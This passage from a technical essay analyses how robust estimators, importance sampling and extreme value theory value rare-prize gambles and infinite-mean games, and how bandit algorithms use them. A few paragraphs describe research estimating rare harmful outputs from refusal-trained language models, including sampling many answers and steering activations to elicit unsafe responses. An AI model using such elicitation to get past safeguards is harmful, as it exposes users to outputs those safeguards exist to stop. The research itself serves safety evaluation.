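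V has dropped out of the formula, so the number of rollouts the planner needs depends only on the probability. If Pascal's mugger promises a trillion times as much and the probability stays the same, the margin of error also grows a trillionfold, and the planner needs as many rollouts as before. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for plain simulation. As p approaches zero, the relative error of the estimated probability goes to zero if and only if np, the expected number of times the event appears, grows without limit.

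### The gamble at three sample sizes

The table shows what each estimator returns for the rare-prize gamble at δ = 0.01, depending on how often the prize occurred. The truncated mean uses the correct second moment, Catoni's estimator uses the correct variance, and the median-of-means uses 37 blocks.

| Estimator | 10,000 rollouts, one prize | 1 million rollouts, one prize | 100 million rollouts, 100 prizes |
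|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Median-of-means | 0 | 0 | usually 740 or 1,110 |
| Trimmed mean (six from each end) | 0 | 0 | 940 |
| Truncated mean | 0 | 0 | about 950 |
| Catoni's estimator | about 20,400 | about 710 | about 990 |

With 10,000 rollouts, the prize usually doesn't appear, and every estimator returns 0. The median-of-means then has a margin of about 121,000, so the planner can be 99% confident that the gamble is worth between −121,000 and 121,000. That interval is too wide to help it decide whether to give up a certain payoff of 1 for the gamble.

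In the 1% of cases where the prize appears, most of the robust estimators still return 0, but Catoni's estimator doesn't, because it reduces the influence of a large deviation without removing it. Its estimate of 20,400 cuts the sample mean's overestimate by about four-fifths but is still far more than 1. A planner that uses it will therefore take the gamble whenever the prize appears in the sample, as it would with the sample mean.

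With a million rollouts, the estimate depends on chance and on the number of blocks. The prize does not appear in 37% of samples, appears once in another 37%, and appears more than once in the rest. The median-of-means is above 0 only if more than half the blocks contain a prize. This essentially never happens with 37 blocks. It happens about 4% of the time with five blocks, which the alternative proof allows at δ = 0.01, about 20% with three, and 63% with one, which is the same as using the sample mean. The planner cannot determine from the data which number of blocks is right for this gamble.

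With 100 million rollouts, each of the 37 blocks has about 2.7 million returns, and the median block usually contains two or three prizes. The estimate is then 740 or 1,110, so the planner takes the gamble. The theorem's margin of error is still about 1,200, so the theorem alone wouldn't rule out a worthless gamble. In practice, the estimate is more likely than not to be positive once there are about 26 million rollouts, when half the blocks should contain a prize.

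The truncated mean starts counting prizes at exactly the threshold derived above. Its cut-off rises with each rollout and passes 10^9 at rollout 4.6 million. The estimator replaces every earlier prize with zero and counts every later prize in full.

### Why a better estimator would not help

No other way of processing the same 10,000 returns would have solved the problem, because the gamble, its mirror image and a plan that always yields 0 can all produce the same list of zeros. The gamble returns only zeros in n rollouts with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls from 99% at 10,000 rollouts to 37% at a million and about 4 × 10^−44 at 100 million.

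Suppose a planner has seen only zeros, which could have come from either the gamble, worth 1,000, or the worthless plan. An estimate of 0 is off by 1,000 if the plan is the gamble. An estimate of 1,000 is off by 1,000 if the plan is worthless, and a planner that trusts it will give up a sure 1 for nothing. An estimate of 500 is off by 500 in both cases.

The planner might instead add an allowance for prizes it hasn't seen. Ten thousand zeros imply, at 99% confidence, that the probability of a prize is below about 0.046%. But a prize of 10^9 with that probability would add 460,000 to the expected value, and the zeros put no limit on how large an unseen prize could be. The planner would have to set the size of the allowance using information from outside the sample.

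This difficulty extends beyond two-valued gambles. For any distribution with a finite mean, Dang and colleagues construct a partner that has a different mean but is hard to distinguish from the original. The partner at most doubles the probability of any set of outcomes, so its variance is at most twice the original's, and every moment that is finite for the original is also finite for the partner. Assuming lighter tails, in the sense of more finite moments, therefore doesn't help a planner tell the two apart. Knowledge of the distribution's structure can help. Dang and colleagues give the example of knowing that it is symmetric about its mean, but a plan with a rare prize and no matching rare loss has a highly asymmetric distribution.

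### Shrinking and fixed trimming

A trimmed mean cannot both estimate the mean and stop a planner from chasing tiny chances of huge prizes, however the designer adjusts the amount of trimming to the number of rollouts.

Trimming protects the planner less as n grows if the trimmed share shrinks. At δ = 0.01, Oliveira and colleagues discard six returns from each end. Six returns are 0.06% of 10,000, which is far more than the prize's probability, but only 0.000006% of 100 million. Because this share vanishes, the trimmed mean converges to the true mean, which the designer wanted the planner to resist in the rare-prize gamble. The planner would therefore accept the gamble on a computer fast enough to draw many samples, after rejecting it on a slower one.

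Trimming a share that shrinks more slowly only delays the point at which the prize counts in the estimate. If the planner trims a fraction 1/√n from each end, the prize is trimmed away until about a trillion rollouts.

If the trimmed share is fixed, the protection lasts, but the estimate converges to a value other than the expected value, as it does with 10% trimming of skewed returns. With 1% trimming at each end, the estimate for the rare-prize gamble converges to 0, and more rollouts make the planner more confident in that wrong value. If the share trimmed from each end is below p, trimming removes only part of the prize's contribution. For example, trimming one return in two million from each end gives a limit of about 500. A designer could argue that the fixed-share limit is a better guide to choice than the mean, which is tail discounting, but that is a claim about what the planner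 should value, and theorems about estimation error don't support it.

The same choice arises with the other estimators. Median-of-means with a fixed number of blocks converges to the mean, because the blocks keep growing. With a fixed block size, it converges to the median of the block averages, which is 0 for any block shorter than about 693,000 rollouts. A truncated mean always excludes the prize if its threshold is fixed below 10^9, but eventually includes it if the threshold keeps rising.

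A designer may also fix the trimmed share to protect against contamination. To tolerate a fraction ε of corrupted samples, Oliveira and colleagues trim εn returns from each end in addition to the usual few, and their error bound gains a term of order σ√ε that doesn't shrink as n grows. For a prize of value V with small probability p, this term is about V√(pε), which exceeds the prize's contribution to the expected value, pV, whenever ε is larger than p. So a planner that allows for one corrupted rollout in a thousand will trim away a one-in-a-million prize, and the resulting error will still be within the guaranteed bound.

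Under a power law, returns have no sharp divide between large and very large, so the bias changes less abruptly as the sample grows, but it can persist in very large samples. For an exponent of 2.1, Newman's formula implies that the top six returns in 10,000 contribute about half of the mean, and the top six in 100 million still contribute about 22%. Trimming six returns from each end would therefore leave a large downward bias even if the planner collected 10,000 times as many samples.

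### Rare catastrophes

A symmetric trimmed mean discards both the best and the worst returns. It therefore leads the planner to undervalue long shots, which many people would welcome, but also to overlook rare disasters.

Suppose a plan yields 2 except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10^9. Its expected value is about −998, and the alternative is again a sure 1. In 99% of samples of 10,000 rollouts, every return is 2, so the planner chooses the dangerous plan with any of the estimators. With more rollouts, a planner using the sample mean rejects the plan once it sees one disaster, which has an even chance of happening within about 693,000 rollouts. The trimmed mean discards up to six disasters, so the planner needs about 6.7 million rollouts for an even chance of rejecting the plan. With 37-block median-of-means, it needs about 26 million, 37 times as many as with the sample mean.

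Small samples can miss rare failures in language models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. They point out that a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million a day will produce an average of about one harmful output a day.

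Most guarantees for robust estimators treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but a planner that underestimates a plan may pass up something good, while one that overestimates a plan may choose it and get less than it expected. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, therefore look for estimators that rarely exceed the true mean. They note that an estimator that always outputs 0 meets this requirement when returns can't be negative, so they also ask which estimator meets it with the least pessimism. The estimator they arrive at reports the lowest mean among all distributions within a certain distance of the observed sample, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much one distribution differs from another.

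With a permitted distance of 4.6/n, this estimator lowers the estimated value of the rare-prize gamble from 100,000 to about 370 if the prize appears once in 10,000 rollouts. If it appears 100 times in 100 million rollouts, the estimate is about 730. The planner still takes the gamble in both cases.

Van Parys and Zwart assume that returns have a lower limit. If there is a small chance of an enormous loss, that limit is too low to be useful. A planner could try to be cautious about such losses by trimming only the best returns, but this biases its estimate downward. If a gamble offers one chance in a million of winning 10^9 and an equal chance of losing it, the true mean is 0, but a planner that trims all the wins and keeps the losses will value it at −1,000.

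### Modelling the tail instead of discarding it

Statisticians who use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, do almost the opposite of trimming. They study the largest observations most closely, because those are the best evidence about still larger ones. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue that as the tail gets heavier, more of the information in a sample lies in its extremes, and the ordinary observations become close to noise.

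One dataset covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The 99th percentile is 137.5 million, so the worst epidemic must account for more than a third of all deaths in the data. Dropping only the largest and the smallest epidemic would cut the average to about 3 million or less.

Cirillo and Taleb instead conclude that 4.9 million is too low. Their method comes from Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, and is meant for quantities that look unbounded in the data but have a distant upper limit. For epidemics, the limit H is the world population, which they take as 7.7 billion. With L as the lower limit, they transform each death toll y into

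z = L − H log((H − y)/(H − L)).

The transformation barely changes the observed values. A toll of 150 million becomes about 151.5 million. But as y approaches H, z goes to infinity, so the transformed variable has no upper limit and the standard theory applies. Above a high threshold, the tails of many distributions are close to a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible family that includes power-law tails. Cirillo and Taleb fit one to the transformed tolls above 200,000, about a third of the sample. The fitted tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, but the mean is finite once they convert it back to the bounded scale. They call this the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data. For epidemics above the threshold, it is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. Using the shadow mean for those epidemics raises the overall mean, which includes the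 smaller ones, from 4.9 million to about 7 million.

Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that the transformation is arbitrary. Many other formulas would also leave the observed tolls almost unchanged and map the world population to infinity, and each would give a different shadow mean. Corral simulates several of them, along with other ways of ending the tail, using the same fitted exponent each time. The mean for epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranges from 2.6 million to 25.7 million deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives the highest figure. Corral finds that their formula produces a peak in probability near the death of everyone on Earth, which he considers unphysical. He concludes that calculating a mean here is pointless and that analysts should measure the risk another way.

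Corral's objection seems right about the exact figure. All these models match for tolls in the historical record but differ for tolls that nobody has observed, so we can't use the 72 epidemics to choose between them. The planner with 10,000 zeros had the same problem. But the objection doesn't justify trimming, which also makes an assumption about the unobserved tail, that it contributes nothing. Cirillo and Taleb at least state their assumption, so others can vary it and see how much the answer changes, as Corral did.

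Extrapolation also needs large observations to extrapolate from. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast how risks will grow when many more people use a model. The forecasts start from the probabilities that test queries will elicit a bad behaviour, and they depend on later queries resembling the test queries. Ten thousand rollouts of the rare-prize gamble provide no such starting point. The gamble has no medium-sized prizes from which to infer the large one, and a tail fitted to 10,000 zeros would miss the large prize, just as trimming does.

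### Importance sampling

If the planner can do more with its model than run it, importance sampling is a better option. The method uses weights to correct for oversampling the rare outcome. Let p(s) be the natural probability of an outcome s, q(s) the probability with which the planner chooses to sample it, and f(s) its value. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(sᵢ) · p(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ).

An outcome that the planner samples at a thousand times its true probability gets a thousandth of the weight, so the estimate equals the true mean on average, provided that q(s) is above zero wherever f(s)p(s) isn't zero.

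In the rare-prize gamble, the planner could sample the prize half the time. The weight on each prize is then 10^−6/0.5, or two in a million, so each prize counts as 2,000. With 100 rollouts, the estimate is 1,000 with a standard error of 100. Ordinary simulation needs 100 million rollouts for the same precision. If the planner sampled only the prize, every weighted return would be exactly 1,000 and one rollout would be enough.

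*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a general rule that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution that matters for the estimate and the one the planner samples from. For the rare prize, D is log(1/p) under ordinary simulation, which gives a million rollouts. If the planner samples the prize half the time, D is log 2, which gives two rollouts.

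*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adds importance sampling to DESPOT, a planner that searches for a good plan across a set of simulated scenarios. In one test, an agent must open one of two doors. There is a 1% chance that a tiger is behind the right-hand door, in which case opening it gives a reward of −10,000. Opening a safe door gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and the correct answer 85% of the time.

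Luo and colleagues show that the best sampling probability for a starting state is proportional to its natural probability times √(m² + v), where m and v are the mean and variance of the total reward from that state. In their estimates, this square root is about 5 when the tiger is on the left and about 756 when it is on the right. Multiplying by the natural probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, gives about 5.1 and 7.6, so the modified planner puts the tiger on the right in 60% of its scenarios. Its average reward was 3.7, compared with −2.2 for the original planner. It came close to the best possible performance with 32 scenarios, while the original still did worse with 500. The modified planner did no better than the original on a standard task without rare, critical states.

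Luo and colleagues first ran 50,000 ordinary simulations of each task to find good sampling probabilities. This works for a 1% risk, but for a one-in-a-million risk there is about a 95% chance that none of the 50,000 would contain the event. The planner then needs other information about which simulations are likely to lead to it. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses splitting, which requires only a measure of how close a simulation is to disaster. Whenever a simulation crosses into a more dangerous zone, the planner starts several copies from that point and averages their results. Angell and colleagues find rare harmful outputs by altering a language model's internal activations to make it unsafe, sampling from the altered model, and reweighting the results. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

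Importance sampling can make an estimate worse if the planner guesses badly about where to look. If the planner samples the important event with probability q, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. Beh and colleagues prove that when q is far smaller than the natural probability p, importance sampling can fail at sample sizes where ordinary simulation succeeds. The planner gets no warning, because it sees only returns without the event. Searching directly for extreme outcomes is also unreliable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that an optimiser may find cases too rare to matter in practice and overlook others that do.

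In Pascal's mugging, however, the planner doesn't have to search for the extreme outcome, because the mugger describes it. The planner can then use importance sampling, which greatly reduces the sampling error without introducing bias, and it takes the gamble after 100 rollouts instead of 100 million. A robust estimator would no longer prevent this, because the weighted returns are all either 0 or 2,000, in roughly equal numbers. With no extreme values to trim, the median-of-means and the trimmed mean both come out near 1,000.

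## Gambles with no finite mean

The rare-prize gamble has a true mean of 1,000, which a planner can approximate with enough rollouts or with importance sampling. Other gambles, such as Newman's fitted law for wars and some simple coin-tossing games, have no finite mean. A robust estimator still returns a number for these, but it is much less clear what it is estimating.

### The St. Petersburg game

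In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and wins 2^k if that happens on toss k. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the puzzle to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. The probability of winning 2^k is 1/2^k, so each possible prize adds exactly 1 to the expected value:

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

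Every win is finite, and three players in four win 4 or less. Yet a planner that maximises expected value would give up any finite amount to play once. It would do the same for a tiny chance of playing, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite.

### Feller's law and the largest win

Let S_n be the total winnings from n games. The probabilist William Feller proved that

S_n / (n log₂ n) → 1 in probability.

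The chance that the ratio differs from 1 by more than any fixed margin tends to zero as n grows, so the average win per game is roughly log₂ n.

*Lecture 15* (Zhou, 2022) derives the law by truncation, ignoring every win above n log₂ n. The chance that n games include such a win is at most 2/log₂ n, which tends to zero. Each prize below the threshold contributes 1 to the mean, so the truncated mean is about log₂ n + log₂(log₂ n), and the first term dominates for large n. The variance of the truncated winnings is small enough that, by Chebyshev's inequality, their average is likely to be close to this mean. But convergence is slow. The chance of at least one win above the threshold is still about 12% in 1,024 games and about 6% in a million. In the 1,024-game case, such a win would add at least 16 to the average.

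Feller's law describes one large n at a time, so it does not imply that a single player's total winnings divided by n log₂ n will settle down as the games continue. Berkes, Györfi and Kevei (2015), in *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit*, cite the known result that, with probability 1, this ratio keeps returning to the neighbourhood of 1 but also exceeds every bound at some point. This happens because game n alone pays more than c · n log₂ n with a probability of at least 1/(c · n log₂ n). These probabilities add up to infinity over all n, so such wins keep occurring however large c is. Kesseböhmer and Schindler (2016), in *Strong laws of large numbers for intermediately trimmed sums*, cite a theorem that no choice of divisors makes the totals settle when independent, non-negative outcomes have an infinite mean.

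Removing one win is enough to change this. If X*_n is the largest win in n games, then

(S_n − X*_n) / (n log₂ n) → 1 almost surely,

so with probability 1 a single player's trimmed ratio does settle at 1. Berkes and colleagues credit this result to Csörgő and Simons (1996), whose *A strong law of large numbers for trimmed sums* covers a wider family of such games. An exceptionally large total nearly always comes from a single win. By the formula that Berkes and colleagues derive, the average of 1,024 games exceeds 1,000 about once in 500 attempts. Without the largest win, it does so about twice in a million. The trimmed average even has a finite mean of its own, although its variance is still infinite until we remove a second win.

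### An estimate that grows with the computing budget

The trimmed average keeps growing, roughly as log₂ n, where n is the number of games. It is about 10 after 1,024 games, about 20 after a million and about 30 after a billion. These figures are rough because the gap between the trimmed average and log₂ n stays random however large n is. In an earlier draft of their paper, Berkes and colleagues prove that the chance of the trimmed average exceeding log₂ n by more than x is at most of order log(x)/x², for every n.

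Suppose a planner must choose between one play of the game and a sure 15. With 1,024 rollouts, it values the game at about 10 and takes the 15. With a million rollouts, it values the game at about 20 and plays. More rollouts could also reverse the planner's choice in the rare-prize gamble, but the estimates for that gamble eventually settled at 1,000. The estimate for this game rises by about 1 each time the number of rollouts doubles, so the planner would give up any sure payoff, however large, if it ran enough rollouts.

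Zhou suggests that about 10 dollars per game is arguably a fair price for someone who plans to play 1,000 times. That is reasonable because the person is buying 1,000 actual games. But a planner's million rollouts all simulate the same single play, and their number depends only on how much computing time the planner had.

A designer can stop the estimate from growing with the number of rollouts by trimming a fixed share of the top outcomes. Trimming the top 1/1,024 gives a value of about 10 for any large number of rollouts, and trimming the top millionth gives about 20, so the designer's choice of share determines the value assigned to the game. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would treat all such figures as lower bounds. They argue that the full game is worth at least as much as any version that stops after a set number of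 tosses, and the values of those versions rise without limit.

Sampling also gives little sign of a St. Petersburg game when a plan has only a remote chance of leading to one. If that chance is one in a million, a trillion rollouts will include about a million games, which will typically add about 0.00002 to the sample mean. A planner that calculated the plan's expected value exactly would get infinity.

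With heavier tails, removing one outcome is not enough. In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of winning more than x falls roughly as 1/x. Under Newman's law for wars, the chance of an intensity above x falls only as x^(−0.8). *Limit Theorems for a Generalized St Petersburg Game* (Gut, 2010) shows that in similar games with tails this heavy, the total winnings, suitably scaled, tend to a random quantity instead of a constant. Kesseböhmer and Schindler explain that removing any fixed number of the largest outcomes won't make such totals converge to a constant. For power laws like this one, the number removed must grow faster than log(log n), where n is the number of outcomes. They also prove that for every non-negative distribution with an infinite mean, one can trim a growing number but a vanishing share of the outcomes so that the remaining total, suitably scaled, converges to a constant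 almost surely.

Their theorem allows more than one trimming rule, and different rules can give very different values. For example, with n = 1,000,000 samples from a power law that has a minimum of 1 and the same exponent as the one for wars, removing the largest log n samples (14) leaves an average of about 60, while removing the largest √n (1,000) leaves about 18. Both rules meet the condition for almost-sure convergence, and both averages grow without limit as n increases.

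### The Pasadena game and weak expectations

In the St. Petersburg game the expected value is at least clearly infinite. Nover and Hájek devised the Pasadena game, in which it is undefined. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss k. If k is odd, the player wins 2^k/k, and if k is even, the player pays 2^k/k. In the order of the tosses, the probability-weighted payoffs are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

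and they add up to log 2, or about 0.69. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, so the total depends on the order. If we take two positive terms for every negative one, as Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) do in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, the same terms add up to 1.5 log 2, or about 1.04. Other orders give any total we like. Nover and Hájek imagine that someone has written the payoffs on cards, dropped them and picked them up in a different order. The game is still the same, so they see no reason to prefer the order of the tosses.

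The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, so it is obviously better. A planner that compares expected values can't rank the two games, because neither has an expected value.

*Strong and weak expectations* (Easwaran, 2008) proposes valuing gambles with no finite mean by their average payoff over repeated plays. A gamble's weak expectation is the number to which this average converges in probability, if there is one. It is log 2 for the Pasadena game and 1 + log 2 for the Altadena game, so the Altadena game ranks higher. If a gamble has a finite mean, its weak expectation equals that mean.

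Easwaran argues that a player who pays slightly more than the weak expectation for each game will very probably be behind after enough games, so the weak expectation should also guide the price of a single game. This holds only if the number of games is fixed in advance. The average payoff eventually reaches arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values with probability 1, so a player who may quit at any time can almost certainly make as much profit as they want at any price. Similarly, a planner that chose when to stop sampling could, in principle, reach any conclusion.

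### Truncation and principal values

Weak expectations are closely related to the truncated mean. Vallentyne and Lauwers give the exact conditions, which go back to Feller. A gamble X has a finite weak expectation v if and only if

- x · P(|X| > x) tends to 0 as x grows, and
- the mean of X, truncated at ±B, tends to v as B grows.

In the Pasadena game, payoffs larger than 2^k/k in absolute value have probability 2^(−k). Multiplying that threshold by the probability gives 1/k, which tends to 0. Raising the truncation threshold B adds payoffs to the mean in order of size, which is also the order of the tosses, so the truncated means tend to log 2. In the St. Petersburg game, x · P(X > x) stays between 1 and 2 for all x ≥ 2, so there is no finite weak expectation.

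Easwaran's *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014) considers the truncation condition alone. A gamble's principal value is the limit of its truncated means, with equal thresholds on either side of zero. Some gambles have a principal value but no weak expectation, including the Arroyo game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Paul Bartha. With probability 1/(k(k+1)), the player wins k + 1 if k is odd and loses k + 1 if k is even. The weighted payoffs are again 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, and the principal value is log 2. But however many games someone plays, there is about a 63% chance that a single payoff shifts the average by more than 1, so the average never settles. In a million Pasadena games, the corresponding chance is about 6%, and it falls as the number of games grows.

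A planner that truncates gains and losses at 1,000 could run a million rollouts of the Arroyo game and get an estimate close to 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.03. Despite this precision, 0.69 is neither the game's mean nor a prediction of anyone's average winnings. It depends on using the same threshold for gains and losses. With gains cut off at 2,000 and losses at 1,000, the planner would get about 1.04. The Pasadena game is less sensitive, because doubling one threshold makes no difference in the limit. To reach 1.04 there, the planner would have to increase the cut-off for gains as the square of the cut-off for losses, for example a trillion for gains and a million for losses.

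Principal values can also depend on where the zero point of the payoff scale is set. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a symmetric St. Petersburg game, with a loss to match each possible gain. Its truncated means are all 0. Adding 1 to every payoff should raise the value to 1, but the truncated means then swing indefinitely between about 0 and about 1 as the threshold rises. This is because each loss is now slightly smaller than the matching gain, so the rising threshold includes the loss first. This cannot happen to a gamble that meets Feller's first condition.

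### Long-run averages and the price of a single play

Several philosophers doubt that long-run results show what a single play is worth. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of the value of a single play and shouldn't be used as one without further information. Someone could raise the same doubt about the rare-prize gamble, but there the axioms of consistent preference support using the expected value without appeal to repetition, if utility is proportional to value. They don't help with the Pasadena game because, as Easwaran notes, Terrence Fine showed that a standard set of axioms is consistent with giving the game any value. The case for a particular price therefore has to rest on the argument from repeated play alone.

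Sprenger and Heesen (2011) dispute that argument in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*. After n games, the average payoff is close to log 2 except with some small probability ε. To treat log 2 as the price, they argue, we must be willing to neglect outcomes with a total probability below ε. But then we could equally well neglect only the worst averages by replacing them with 0, which leaves a limited downside and an infinite expected value. If we neglect only the best averages, the expected value is minus infinity. A defender could insist on neglecting both ends evenly, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that one way of neglecting outcomes is privileged. They turn instead to bounded utility.

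The objection weakens the inference from convergence over many games to the price of a single game, and a planner that will carry out its plan only once depends on that inference. The convergence still holds. A player who pays 0.80 for each Pasadena game will almost certainly be behind after enough games, whichever outcomes anyone chooses to neglect.

Vallentyne and Lauwers defend weak expectations, although they say they are outlining a framework, not offering a compelling proof. They hold that assessments of value must rest on how long-run averages behave. If so, Feller's conditions favour one order of summation, from the smallest payoffs to the largest, contrary to what Nover and Hájek suggest. Vallentyne finds the rule compelling in general, but Lauwers accepts it only for one-stage lotteries. Their disagreement matters for planners because most plans involve a series of chance events.

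They also extend the idea to gambles whose averages don't converge. They assign the interval value [0, 1] to a version of the Pasadena gamble in which the signs of the payoffs are arranged so that the truncated means swing between 0 and 1 forever. This makes the gamble better than any sure loss and no better than a sure payoff of 1.

Their other extension, which builds on work by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, is probably more useful to a planner. It compares two gambles that depend on the same chance events by taking the expected value of the difference in their payoffs. Suppose a variant of the St. Petersburg game pays 0.2 less if the first toss is heads and 1 more if it is tails. Both games have infinite expected value, but the difference has a mean of ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 1 = 0.4, so the variant is better by that amount. A planner could estimate this by using the same simulated tosses for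 both games and averaging the differences. A hundred rollouts would give a standard error of 0.06, whereas separate estimates for the two games would be far too noisy to compare.

Suppose this method is used to compare two games with the same St. Petersburg-style prizes and the same odds, where each pays only when the other pays nothing. The difference between them has no weak expectation, so Vallentyne and Lauwers conclude that the games are incomparable, although most people would call them equally good. A planner that used this method could not rank two plans with these payoffs or treat them as equal.

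## Robust estimates in bandits, reinforcement learning and tree search

A planner can use early results to decide which plan to simulate next, instead of running the same number of rollouts for every plan. This saves effort on poor plans, but the planner may drop a good one after an unlucky start. To manage this trade-off, it needs an estimate of each plan's mean return and a measure of how wrong that estimate could be. When returns are heavy-tailed, the sample mean is a poor estimate and its error is hard to bound.

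### Bandits and regret

The simplest version of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of n rounds, an agent chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from that arm's unknown distribution. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the arm with the highest mean. If that mean is μ* and the agent chooses arm I_t in round t, the regret is

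R_n = n μ* − Σ E[μ(I_t)],

where μ(I_t) is the true mean of the chosen arm.

This formula doesn't include the rewards that the agent actually receives. Suppose the two arms are a sure 1 and the rare-prize gamble. An agent that takes the sure 1 for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 999,000 and a total reward of 1,000. An agent that always takes the gamble over the same rounds has zero regret but a 99.9% chance of receiving no reward.

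An algorithm with low regret must therefore learn to take the gamble. The bandit and reinforcement learning methods below all use this standard. They rely on robust estimators to find the action with the highest expected value sooner, so they don't make an agent permanently resistant to tiny chances of huge prizes.

### Robust upper-confidence-bound selection

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms add an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's estimated mean and choose the arm with the highest total. An arm can come out on top because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly tried it. Bubeck and colleagues adapted this method to heavy tails. If every arm has a variance of at most v, the agent does the following in round t:

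1. For each arm, it computes a robust estimate of the mean from the s rewards it has seen from that arm, with δ set to 1/t².
2. It adds a confidence width of √(c v log(t²)/s), where the constant c depends on the estimator. An untried arm gets an infinite total.
3. It chooses the arm with the highest total and records the reward.

The agent can choose an inferior arm for only three reasons. The best arm's total may be below its true mean, the inferior arm's estimate may be too high by more than its width, or the agent may not yet have tried the inferior arm often enough for its width to be small compared with the gap Δ between the two means. Because δ shrinks as 1/t², the first two errors cause only a few bad choices, however long the agent plays. The third reason no longer applies once the agent has tried the inferior arm on the order of v log(n)/Δ² times. Each bad choice adds Δ to the regret,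 so the regret from that arm is of order v log(n)/Δ. This is the best possible order even for bounded rewards, and Bubeck and colleagues find it remarkable that a finite variance is enough.

The sample mean would not work in this procedure. With δ = 1/t², Chebyshev's inequality gives a width of σt/√s. Since s can't exceed t, the width is at least σ√t, so it keeps growing even for an arm that the agent tries in every round. Every arm keeps looking potentially excellent, so the agent never settles on one.

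With Catoni's estimator, c is 4. In the choice between the sure 1 and the rare-prize gamble, v is 10^12 and the gap is 999. Over a trillion rounds, the sure arm's width drops below half the gap after the agent has tried that arm about 890 million times. From then on the agent almost always takes the gamble, so it chooses the sure 1 in fewer than 0.1% of the rounds. Catoni's estimator requires the agent to store every reward, whereas the truncated mean requires only a running total.

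When the variance is infinite, the agent can still learn if the rewards have a finite moment of some order q between 1 and 2, but much more slowly. The factor 1/Δ in the regret becomes (1/Δ)^(1/(q−1)). For a gap Δ of 0.01, this factor is 100 at q = 2, 10,000 at q = 1.5 and 10^20 at q = 1.1. With the worst-case gaps, regret grows roughly as n^(1/q). After a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 at q = 2 and about 285,000 at q = 1.1.

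Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better, using two arms that pay only rare prizes. When the arms' means differ by 0.01 and the variance is finite, one arm pays 50 with probability 4 in 10,000 and the other pays 50 with probability 2 in 10,000. At q = 1.5, the prize becomes 2,500 and the probabilities become 8 and 4 in a million. The agent can tell the arms apart only by counting prizes, which arrive less often as the tail gets heavier.

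### Contextual and linear bandits

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees features of each option before choosing and learns a function that predicts the mean reward from them. The usual regret bounds grow in proportion to R, the range of possible rewards. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that depend on the variance instead, and only logarithmically on R. This is meant for cases such as online recommendations, where most users don't click and the variance is far smaller than the range allows. The difference is large for the rare-prize gamble, where R is 10^9 and σ is 10^6. If we ignore constants and the complexity of the function class, a bound of order σ√n on total regret falls to about 1,000 per round after a million rounds, while a bound of order R√n takes a trillion rounds to fall that far.

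The algorithm applies Catoni's estimator to the difference in squared prediction error between two candidate functions, not directly to the rewards. This prevents a few extreme rewards from making a bad function look good. The agent keeps every function that fits nearly as well as the best one and chooses the option with the highest reward predicted by any of them.

This algorithm requires the agent to know the variance in each round. Ye and colleagues also give a version for unknown variances, which assumes that the variance of the squared noise is at most a constant times the variance of the noise. For the rare-prize gamble, that constant is about 10^18. The regret bound includes its square root, about 10^9, which is the size of the prize. The bound therefore depends on the range again, though in a term that hardly grows with the number of rounds. The results are theoretical, and Ye and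 colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are not easy to implement.

They also prove that regret must grow with the variance of the options the agent tries, even if the best option has no variance. An agent choosing between a sure payoff and a gamble with an unknown mean has to try the gamble many times to rule it out.

In a linear bandit, the mean reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025) assume only that the noise has a bounded moment of order q. Their algorithm works in phases, each requiring twice the precision of the last. In each phase, it samples the remaining options in proportions that make the estimates as stable as possible, computes a robust mean for each option, fits the weights to those means, and eliminates clearly inferior options.

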